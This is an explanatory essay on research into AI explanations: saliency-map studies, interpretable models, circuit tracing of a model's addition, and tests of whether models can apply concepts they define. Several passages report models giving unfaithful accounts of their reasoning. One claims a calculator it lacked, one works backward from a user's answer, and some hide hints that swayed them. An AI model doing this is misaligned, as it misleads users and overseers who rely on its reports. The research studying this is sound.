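Whatever the theorems imply, researchers can test whether an explanation helps people. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) did this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 online participants, about 240 of whom provided usable data for each of three tasks. Participants saw pictures along with a classifier's answers, some with saliency maps and some without. They then predicted the classifier's answers to new pictures without maps, so that they couldn't read the answers off the explanations.

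The first task was a new version of the wolf and husky task. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that most people can't tell apart. The third used a classifier that often confused two species of fox. Colin and colleagues also added a control group, which the 2016 experiment had lacked. People in this group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture and had nothing to do with the classifier.

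The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last of three rounds, for two of the six methods tested. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several copies of a picture, each with a little noise added.

| Task | No map | Irrelevant map | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies | 62.9 | 61.4 | 78.0 | 84.1 |
| Leaves | 78.6 | 80.2 | 86.3 | 82.4 |
| Foxes | 58.8 | 48.5 | 61.4 | 54.1 |

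The husky result held up with many more people and a harder test. The irrelevant maps didn't help, so the improvement came from what the real maps showed rather than from participants paying closer attention. SmoothGrad also helped with the leaves, where participants had no expertise. None of the six methods made a significant difference with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues suspect this is because a map shows where to look but not what to look for. If the map highlights snow, the viewer understands the rule. But both species have ears, so if it highlights a fox's ears, she still doesn't know whether their length or their shape made the difference. The maps were also less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in the two classes, which supports this explanation. That correlation covers only three tasks, but the explanation fits the results better than the obvious alternative,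 that the fox maps were less faithful. On a standard measure of faithfulness, the fox maps were no worse than the others, and some of the methods that scored best were among the least useful to people.

To avoid the expense of such experiments, researchers have tried using language models in place of the human predictors. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, find that the models mostly answer the original question themselves rather than predict the classifier's answer. In tests where half of the classifier's answers were wrong, always giving the correct answer would have matched the classifier 50% of the time. On several datasets a language model matched it more than 70% of the time without seeing any examples of its behaviour, presumably because the two systems tend to make the same mistakes. Adding explanations, including LIME's, changed the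 language model's predictions only slightly, so an excellent explanation could still score poorly in such a test. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task with people at only about $50.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks that for many important decisions nobody should need these tools. She argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, she concludes that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

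In another husky example, Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look nearly identical. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which makes it look more informative than it is.

Her more serious example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the tool's scores, found that the formula included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. ProPublica's formula could therefore, she argues, match the scores without describing how COMPAS works, as with the postcode lender. A tool that doesn't use race can still treat people unacceptably.

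Rudin would replace such models with ones short enough to read. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistyped 1% of them, over half of all defendants would have at least one error in their file. She reports that three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does. When the data come as a table of meaningful features, she argues, simple models are usually about as accurate as complicated ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states her conclusion that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate.

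This is persuasive for bail and credit, but it is much less clear what a readable model would look like for photographs or language. There is no equivalent of the three-rule model that can recognise a husky. Rudin says some kinds of readability are possible in image recognition without losing accuracy, though she accepts that readability is harder even to define there. Ribeiro and colleagues had already objected that a model with five or ten features is no use for classifying text.

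Even where readable models exist, people have to read them well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model added a fixed number of dollars for each bathroom, each square foot, and so on. Some participants saw the whole formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model had either two features or eight. The researchers kept the predictions the same for everyone on nearly every apartment, so that only the presentation differed.

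As Rudin would expect, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than the other groups, so a model can be completely open and still have too many parts for people to use.

The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not adjust for how few bedrooms there were, so its price was far too high. Surprisingly, participants who could see the formula, including the $350,000, corrected the model's price less than those who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants who saw the formula also made worse estimates of the actual selling price.

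Rudin could fairly reply that the participants were members of the public paid $2.50 for a few minutes' work, while her readers would be judges, auditors and engineers. An engineer who studied the formula for an afternoon would probably find the bathroom problem and could then fix it for everyone. But Rudin also argues that a judge using a transparent tool would see directly that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime. The apartment experiments give a reason to doubt that, because participants mostly failed to use the relevant fact even though it was on the screen.

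### Better decisions, or more agreement?

Explaining a recommendation could improve people's decisions by leading them to accept good advice more often or to reject bad advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that separates these two effects. Participants received advice from an AI system, with or without an explanation in words. Explanations raised the share of cases in which people accepted correct advice or overrode incorrect advice. The increase was 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as a single recommendation and 3.8 points when it was broken down by type of input.

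When the advice was wrong, however, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one. The difference could be chance, and the data are also compatible with a modest improvement. But the overall gain evidently came from people accepting correct advice more often. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

Getting people to agree with a system more often still helps if the system is usually right. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 5% more of all recommendations, whether right or wrong. If the system is right in 90 out of 100 cases, they gain 4.5 correct decisions and lose 0.5. If it is right in only 50, the gains and losses cancel out, and below that the explanation does harm. In the apartment experiments, people with a model estimated the prices of typical apartments better than people without one, and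 would have done better still by copying it. Seeing the model's formula didn't make them follow it more closely. For the odd apartment with two bathrooms, they would have done better without a model.

A developer can use an explanation like the snow patches to recognise that a system is unfit for use before anyone relies on it. The developer has time to make this single judgement about the whole system, whereas a person who checks recommendations one by one has to notice the particular case in which a generally good system has gone wrong.

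Explanations are only one way to make people less likely to accept bad advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes them from methods that make people consider the evidence for themselves. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to price every apartment before telling them anything about the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants who saw it in the first two experiments, although the researchers also changed other details, such as the order of the apartments.

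The fourth experiment tested this more directly by showing some participants a note that certain apartments had unusual layouts. Among people who saw the note, those with the formula did essentially as well as those without it, which suggests that the formula had been distracting people from the apartment itself. Adding a note is easy, but the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. Anyone else would need a way to detect unusual cases, which is a separate task from explaining the model.

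## Adding 36 and 59: a model that describes one method and uses another

People can ask a language model how it reached an answer, which they can't do with an image classifier. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

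Children learn this method at school, and it gives the right answer. But researchers at Anthropic had traced the computation inside the model and found that it used a different method.

### Tracing a sum

The individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each one usually has several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate much of the model's internal processing with 30 million artificial units called features. Only a few features are active at any time, and many respond to something a person can recognise. To find out what the arithmetic features respond to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

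They then worked backwards from the answer, calculating how much each active feature contributed to later ones, and made a diagram of the computation. Because the diagram describes the imitation, it provides only hypotheses about the original model. The researchers tested these by suppressing a group of features in the original and checking whether its output changed as they expected from the diagram.

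For 36 + 59, the diagram shows two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the total. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates another for a sum near 92. The second route works out the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a kind of table entry for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

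The estimate can be off by a few and the answer will still be right, because the last digit corrects it. The diagram has no step where the model carries a 1. A child needs that step because she adds the tens and ones separately, whereas the model's estimate is based on both full numbers.

When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The diagram correctly predicted that the last digit would change and the rough size would not, but it didn't predict the exact last digit in the second test.

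The table entry for 6 and 9 is also activated by text that doesn't ask for a sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 0 would have appeared in 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. Replacing the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction of the year to 1998.

### Where "carried the 1" came from

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the 95 that the model gave in the conversation where it explained itself. They found the same set of features as when it was given only the sum, so it had not switched to the school method for that conversation. Its explanation was partly right, since it has memorised the one-digit sums and does look up the sum of 6 and 9. But the carried 1 and the separate sum of the tens match nothing in the diagram.

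According to the researchers, the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. To do well in training on sums, it only had to get the right number, by any steps. To do well in training on explanations, it had to reproduce what people write, which is mostly about carrying. Neither required the model's explanation to match its own method. If people had always described adding as estimating the total and then fixing the last digit, the model would presumably have said the same, which would have happened to be closer to what it does.

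The explanation also comes from a separate computation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explaining an answer runs again with that answer as part of its input. This second run might use the internal representations that produced the answer, but it isn't guaranteed to. It could construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone, as a person could after reading "36 + 59 = 95" in someone else's handwriting.

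For a model's report to count as introspection, *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires a causal connection between the report and the internal state or process it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the connection must not run through the model's own earlier output. A model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard type of language model, because it was trained to, without examining anything inside itself. Similarly, a model that did carry the 1 might say so only because people describe addition that way.

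A false account of this kind does little harm to someone who only wants the total, but it would mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. A child who forgets to carry gets 85, but we have no particular reason to expect that mistake from a model that estimates the total and looks up the last digit.

### What the trace leaves out

The researchers' diagram is itself an explanation, so it needs the same scrutiny as the model's own explanation. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The diagrams also include "error nodes" for the parts of the model's computation that the features fail to reproduce, and nobody can interpret these nodes.

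The method also treats as fixed which earlier words the model uses at each point, so it can't explain why the model used those and not others. In the journal example, it doesn't show how the model recognised that it should add the volume number to a year.

Another gap is that the researchers traced how the model produced the number 95, but not how it produced the explanation about carrying that followed. They infer the explanation's origin from how training works. The inference is a good one, but a trace of the explanation itself would be more direct evidence.

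Other research suggests that some models do keep track of carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds that when a model adds several numbers, internal states leading to the same digit form separate strands, depending on the carry from the previous column. *Close enough?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models adding numbers of about ten digits tended to be off by one, because noise pushed an internal carry signal over the boundary between two digits. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) questions whether the addition mechanisms researchers have found so far are the only ones, or even the ones that matter, given how essential carrying is to addition.

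These findings come from other models and mostly from harder sums, so they don't show that Claude 3.5 Haiku told the truth about 36 + 59. But they are a reason to be cautious about saying it didn't carry, since the researchers looked only at the features they could see and found no carrying there.

### A network that adds on circles

A smaller network is easier to describe completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one only to add modulo 113, where the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised those first, and it took about 10,000 passes through them to learn to add nearly all the pairs it had never seen.

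An ordinary clock shows how it does this. Ten o'clock is 300° clockwise from the top, and five hours is a turn of 150°. Together they make 450°, which is a full turn and another 90°, so the hand ends at three o'clock. The network has no hand to turn, but it can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, and two standard identities give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

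sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 300° and 150°, the first identity gives −0.43 + 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is three o'clock.

The network uses five circles at once. Each step from one number to the next moves 14/113 of a turn around the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn around the others. After using the identities to combine a and b on every circle, the network gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

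Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), added up over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. That is a whole number of turns on every circle, so every cosine is 1. If the five circles count equally, the right answer to 100 + 50 scores 5. The wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 on the first circle, so it would be almost indistinguishable from the right answer if the network used only that circle. Over all five it scores 1.4, because its cosines on two of the circles are negative. The answer 38, which is off by one, scores about −2.

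Nanda and colleagues checked this description against the trained network. A weighted version of the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with the formula's values reduced the network's error. Removing the five key frequencies made the network perform no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance, which suggests that the description omits mostly noise.

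This is close to a complete explanation of how the network gets nearly every sum right, using a method no person uses to add. People can follow the method because each step is school trigonometry, but they would be unlikely to guess it from the answers, since other methods can produce the same ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that small networks trained on this task can learn qualitatively different mechanisms if the researcher changes the training settings.

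### Circles in language models

Some language models seem to do something similar to adding on circles, although nobody trained them specifically to do it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models that anyone can download: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These could add two numbers below 100 with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively. All three represent numbers using a helix, which is a circle stretched out along a line. They combine a number's position on a straight line with its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

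On the circle that repeats every 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. They add up to 1.5 turns, which ends halfway round, at the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, they add up to 0.95 of a turn, the position of 95.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with the ones the helix formula gives for a different number. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the answer to the new sum. In GPT-J, inserting the model's real activations for the different number raised the score by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Using the helix formula raised it by 7.21, while using a formula made from ordinary powers of the number raised it by only 3.09.

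Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find the step that combines the two numbers. They suspect that GPT-J uses the same trigonometric identities as Nanda and colleagues' network, but they couldn't isolate them, and think a model may combine this method with others. The helix also worked less well for some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5.

The results fit fairly well with the two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because a circle that repeats every 10 captures the last digit and the straight line captures the rough size. *Close enough?* summarises a 2024 study that found a similar split in other models, which used slow waves for the size of an answer and fast ones for its remainder.

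*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama 3.1 8B counts months by doing ordinary base-10 addition and then converting the result. To find the month six months after October, it would add 10 and 6 to get 16 and then turn 16 into April. Even someone who knew that the model uses circles to represent numbers could easily have guessed wrongly that it counts months on a circle of 12.

### How often do models leave out the real reason?

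A single false account of how a model did a sum doesn't show that such accounts are common. Lindsey and colleagues also traced some chains of thought, and one was faithful. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it found the square root of 64, as it said it had, and an incorrect suggestion from the user didn't change its answer.

The model did worse with the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. In one case it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the trace. In another, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning led to the new answer instead.

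Researchers can look for this behaviour on a larger scale without tracing the model's internal computation. They ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. As Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, if removing the hint changes the answer, the hint mattered. Researchers can then read the model's reasoning to see whether it mentions the hint.

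In an influential early experiment in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 hints towards wrong answers. The hints reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The team reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed the hint, and only one mentioned the hint. The others gave ordinary-sounding arguments for the wrong answer.

Those models wrote out their reasoning only because someone asked them to. Newer "reasoning models" get extra training to produce long chains of thought before they answer, and Anthropic ran a similar test on two of them in 2025. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. These rates are much higher than the earlier one in 426, though the tests differed. Both models still usually left out a hint that had changed their answer.

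The researchers counted only cases in which a planted hint had changed the answer. A chain of thought can omit the hint and still correctly report other things that mattered, so the results don't show that most of what these models write about their reasoning is false. *What Would Falsify It?* also notes that the computation that wrote the explanation may never have involved the hint, or may have used it without naming it, and that the transcript looks the same in both cases.

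Mayne and colleagues have a different complaint, that these tests depend on hints misleading the model. As models improve, hints should mislead them less often, leaving researchers fewer cases to examine even if the models are no better at explaining themselves.

Hint tests can also make progress look faster than it is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method for improving models' explanations that gained 35 percentage points on a hint test but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions. People misreport their own reasons too, so an occasional false explanation from a model is not surprising. It would be useful to know how often this happens when nobody has planted a hint, but hint tests can't measure that.

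### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

A model can copy a suggested answer without mentioning it, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps. In both cases, it can complete the task even if its explanation is false. If a problem takes more steps than the model can manage internally, it has to write down intermediate results, where readers can see them, and use them later. On this view, tests with planted hints give too pessimistic a picture of written reasoning because the hints are so easy to use.

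METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in 2025 by making the hints harder. The models had to work out the suggested answer from a clue instead of reading it directly. When the clue was too complex for a model to use without written reasoning, the reasoning almost always showed the model using it.

Anthropic had found that models mentioned hints less often when the questions were harder, so models aren't necessarily more candid about hard questions in general. The two findings are compatible, because a model can copy a ready-made answer to a hard question as easily as to an easy one. Its candor depends on whether it needs written steps to use the thing that influences it.

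The results from 2026 are mixed. Mayne and colleagues found that chains of thought, like other self-explanations, helped predictors anticipate a model's answers to related questions. But Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in response to ordinary prompts, and found many cases in reasoning models whose cause was hard to predict even with access to the chain of thought. In some of these cases, the chain of thought was unfaithful. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitoring chains of thought was becoming less reliable.

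The argument from necessity also assumes that the model can do the task if it writes out the steps. The model couldn't compute the cosine of 23,423 even with steps, but it wrote them anyway. A reader who checked the final multiplication would have found no error, because 5 × 0.8 is 4.

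## The ABAB rhyme: explaining a concept correctly and failing to apply it

Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers correctly and then misdescribed how it had done it. A model can also explain something correctly and then fail to do it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyming scheme is, and it correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing and asked it to fill in a word that fit the scheme. The first line ended in "out", so "about" would have worked. GPT-4o chose "soft", which sounds more like "frost" and "lost", the words at the end of the second and fourth lines. When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it doesn't.

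GPT-4o was explaining a concept here, not one of its own decisions, but people use both kinds of explanation to predict what the explainer will do. A teacher who hears a pupil define ABAB correctly will expect the pupil to find a rhyme for "out". Mancoridis and colleagues ask why that expectation is reasonable for a pupil and whether it is also reasonable for a language model.

### Why we trust a pupil's definition

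Nobody can test a pupil on every possible poem, but people misunderstand concepts in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner who knows the common mistakes can detect them all with a few questions.

Mancoridis and colleagues put this in mathematical terms. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that gives each relevant piece of text x a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have, and Fₗ is the set that language models can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which the following holds:

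if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In other words, any person who gets all the keystone questions right must have understood the concept.

Suppose people only ever take "haiku" to mean a 5-7-5 poem, a 5-8-5 poem, or any poem with three lines. Asking whether a particular 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is then enough to test a person's understanding, because only people with the correct interpretation will say no. A model that accepts every three-line poem except those with eight syllables in the middle line would also pass this test, but it would accept a poem with lines of 2, 11 and 4 syllables. The examiner had no reason to check for this mistake, because no person makes it.

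The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation of a concept, f, agrees with the correct one, f\*, on every question in S but differs from it somewhere else. An exam written for people is a valid test of models if every way models might interpret the concept (Fₗ) is also a way people might interpret it (Fₕ). If models can misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't, passing the exam is weaker evidence that they understand it.

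A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on other questions from the same source. But people mostly want models to do other things, and how well the score predicts performance on those depends on whether the assumption about misunderstandings holds.

### Thirty-two concepts

To test the assumption, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as an apparent sign of understanding. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices), and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Of the 224 definitions, 211 (94.2%) were correct.

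Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task. It had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept, write an instance that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

The classifying score of 0.55 means that about 27.5% of the answers were wrong. A model that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin gets half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classifying to make 1 mean chance. They didn't double the rates for generating and editing, so 0.40 does mean 40%. (The conference version of the paper prints 0.44 as the overall figure for classifying, which looks like an error, because the seven models' scores in the same table average 0.55.) *Let's look at another LLMs lack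 true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the doubling inflates the numbers. This is a fair complaint about presentation, but the post then halves all three rates, which makes failures at generating and editing look half as common as they were.

The overall rates also conceal large differences between subjects. Averaging the seven models' scores, and undoing the doubling, gives these percentages of failures:

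| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

When inventing examples, the models did worst in game theory and best on psychological biases. The overall rate for editing mostly reflects game theory, which accounted for 630 of the 791 edits.

In the rhyme example, GPT-4o also rejected its own answer. To see how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five valid and five invalid examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its examples were valid. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest rate, at 32%, while the rate for OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, was below 2%.

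This matters because a model might have a wrong but consistent idea of a concept. Someone who learned that idea could predict the model's mistakes, as with the pupil who always writes 5-8-5 haikus. GPT-4o's idea of rhyme wasn't consistent, since a model that took "soft" to rhyme with "out" would have answered that they rhyme when asked. But consistency doesn't guarantee correct use. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3 (2% against 6.5%) but failed more of the editing tasks (52% against 36%).

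The researchers also tried a procedure that needs no human graders. When a model correctly answered a question from a standard exam, they asked it to write related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. One Claude model invented a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Any such disagreement means the model made a mistake in answering or grading, but the procedure misses mistakes that the model makes in both steps. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore regard the resulting rate of 0.62 (31% before doubling) as a lower bound on the rate of potemkins.

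This figure is a lower bound on mistakes, but some of the mistakes may not be misunderstandings. The researchers also had each model insert a subtle error into its answer and checked whether it marked the altered answer wrong. A model that understood the concept could fail this test by inserting an error too slight to count. The instructions also told the grader to accept an answer only if all of its reasoning was correct, so a harmless slip in the reasoning could cause a disagreement about a correct answer.

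### How much of the failure is about the concept?

Some of the original tasks were hard for reasons that had little to do with the concept. In game theory, a model might have to invent a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and exactly four Pareto optimal outcomes (ones where no player can do better without another doing worse). An economics student who understood Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong without pencil and paper. The models classified 79% of the game theory examples correctly, so they probably made many of their mistakes in generating examples because they lost track of the numbers.

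Experts can dispute the answers to the psychological examples. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired psychologists through the freelancing site Upwork to say which biases the writers showed. In one post, a 19-year-old worries because his girlfriend guards her phone and never talks about herself. Psychologists could reasonably disagree about whether he is showing naive cynicism, which means assuming that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. Three psychologists voted on each question, and a model that sided with the minority counted as wrong. The models did worse on these posts than on any other classification task, even though they could usually write good examples of the same biases. This suggests that the posts were at least part of the problem.

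Neither objection applies to the rhyme or to another of the examples, since both are easy and have clear answers. In the second example, GPT-4o explained that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, then failed to name a length that would make a triangle with sides of 7 and 2 (anything between 5 and 9 works). But the prompt asked for only the number, so the model couldn't write out any working, which may have made the question harder than it looks.

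The study's most important gap is that no people took the test. Mancoridis and colleagues call GPT-4o's answers about the rhyme "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give", and list other mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. But they chose those examples to make the point. One objection in the critical post is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and anyone who has taught will probably agree. The researchers concede that one might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until the student has used it a few times.

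This objection affects the theory as well as the numbers. If some people can define a haiku but can't write one, then the definition isn't a keystone, and a model with the same failing doesn't have potemkin understanding in the paper's sense.

However, the study's practical warning requires only that a correct definition be weaker evidence about a model than about a person, which is plausible even without a human baseline. One of the 32 concepts is accismus, the pretended refusal of something one wants. Most people who can define it probably learned it on a literature course, along with examples and exercises, so they have usually practised using it. A language model has been trained on so much text that it can define nearly any concept, whether or not it can use it. Even the critical post includes a guess that people would fail less often than the 20 to 30% it calculates for the models.

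A fair comparison would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to people who could define the concepts unaided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often give human participants instructions and practice trials, but give models neither practice nor examples. It also recommends distinguishing competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how well someone uses that ability on a given occasion. A child who understands that other people can have false beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because she doesn't follow the wording of the question. GPT-4o evidently had some competence at rhyme, because it recognized that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, but it didn't use that competence when choosing the word.

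### Newer models

The seven models came out in 2024 and early 2025, and current models are much more capable. Studies from 2026 use different tests, so they can't show how a current model would do on the 32 concepts, but they give some idea of whether the problem persists.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. It tests whether models can follow a definition given in a document, such as a contract that uses a word in an unusual sense. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra rarely had trouble applying the definition. The study mainly examines cases where the definition is missing and the model has to detect that one is needed.

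The strongest models also contradict themselves very little on at least one measure. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and that her train has an 80% chance of being late if it rains and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She should put the overall chance of a late train at 50%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests models in this way, comparing their direct estimates with those implied by their other answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Models from the Gemini and Claude Haiku families did much worse on claims made up of several smaller claims.

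Other tests still find a wide gap between knowing a concept and using it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) asks models about the mental states of characters in stories, then asks them to use that knowledge to predict or judge the characters' behaviour. On one set of stories, a Llama model identified the mental state correctly 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the questions about behaviour correctly. The smallest gap on that set was 21 points. The gap varied a lot with the model and the task, and the study closed part of it.

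Models can have trouble with definitions even before they try to apply them. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) finds that models know the terms well and can tell when one appears in the wrong context. But they don't reliably judge whether a definition is right, and sometimes reject correct ones.

So the best models of 2026 can generally follow a definition they have been given, and GPT-4o's trouble with "soft" would be a poor guide to how they will behave. But we also shouldn't assume that a model can apply every concept it can explain, because the gap between explaining and applying depends heavily on the task.

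### Choosing what to ask a model

A correct answer misleads people only if they draw the wrong conclusion from it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), two of whom were also on the potemkin team, had already studied how people draw such conclusions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected 18,972 judgements from online participants, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

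The researchers call the pattern of these revisions the human generalisation function. They write b(x | x′, f) for a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after she has seen its answer to question x′. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. Someone who sees a model solve a physics problem will probably expect it to manage elementary maths, but won't conclude anything about its knowledge of Japanese literature. To find more pairs that changed people's minds, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the early responses and used it to choose later questions. This small model could predict the revisions fairly well, so people generalise in consistent ways.

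These habits work for judging other people, but they can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can do arithmetic perfectly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. This would be bizarre in a person, because multivariable calculus builds on single-variable calculus. A user who sees the stronger model do arithmetic and multivariable calculus will naturally assume it can do everything in between.

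Suppose she has ten questions of each type. She realises that the weaker model can only do arithmetic, so she gives it those ten questions and gets ten right answers. She gives the stronger model all 30 and gets 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The researchers measure performance on the questions that people choose as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weaker model scores 100% and the stronger one 67%, although the stronger model can answer every question that the weaker one can. On all 30 questions, the weaker model would have scored only 33%.

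Whether the user is worse off depends on how much mistakes harm her. If she gains 1 point for a right answer and loses c points for a wrong one, she ends up with 10 points using the weaker model and 20 − 10c using the stronger one. The stronger model is better for her if c is less than 1, as it might be if she can easily check the answers, and the weaker model is better if c is greater than 1.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They predicted what people would believe each model could do, and used those predictions to work out which questions people would give it. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but the trend reversed when mistakes mattered a lot. More capable models such as GPT-4 could then do worse, because a few good answers made people overconfident about what else the models could do.

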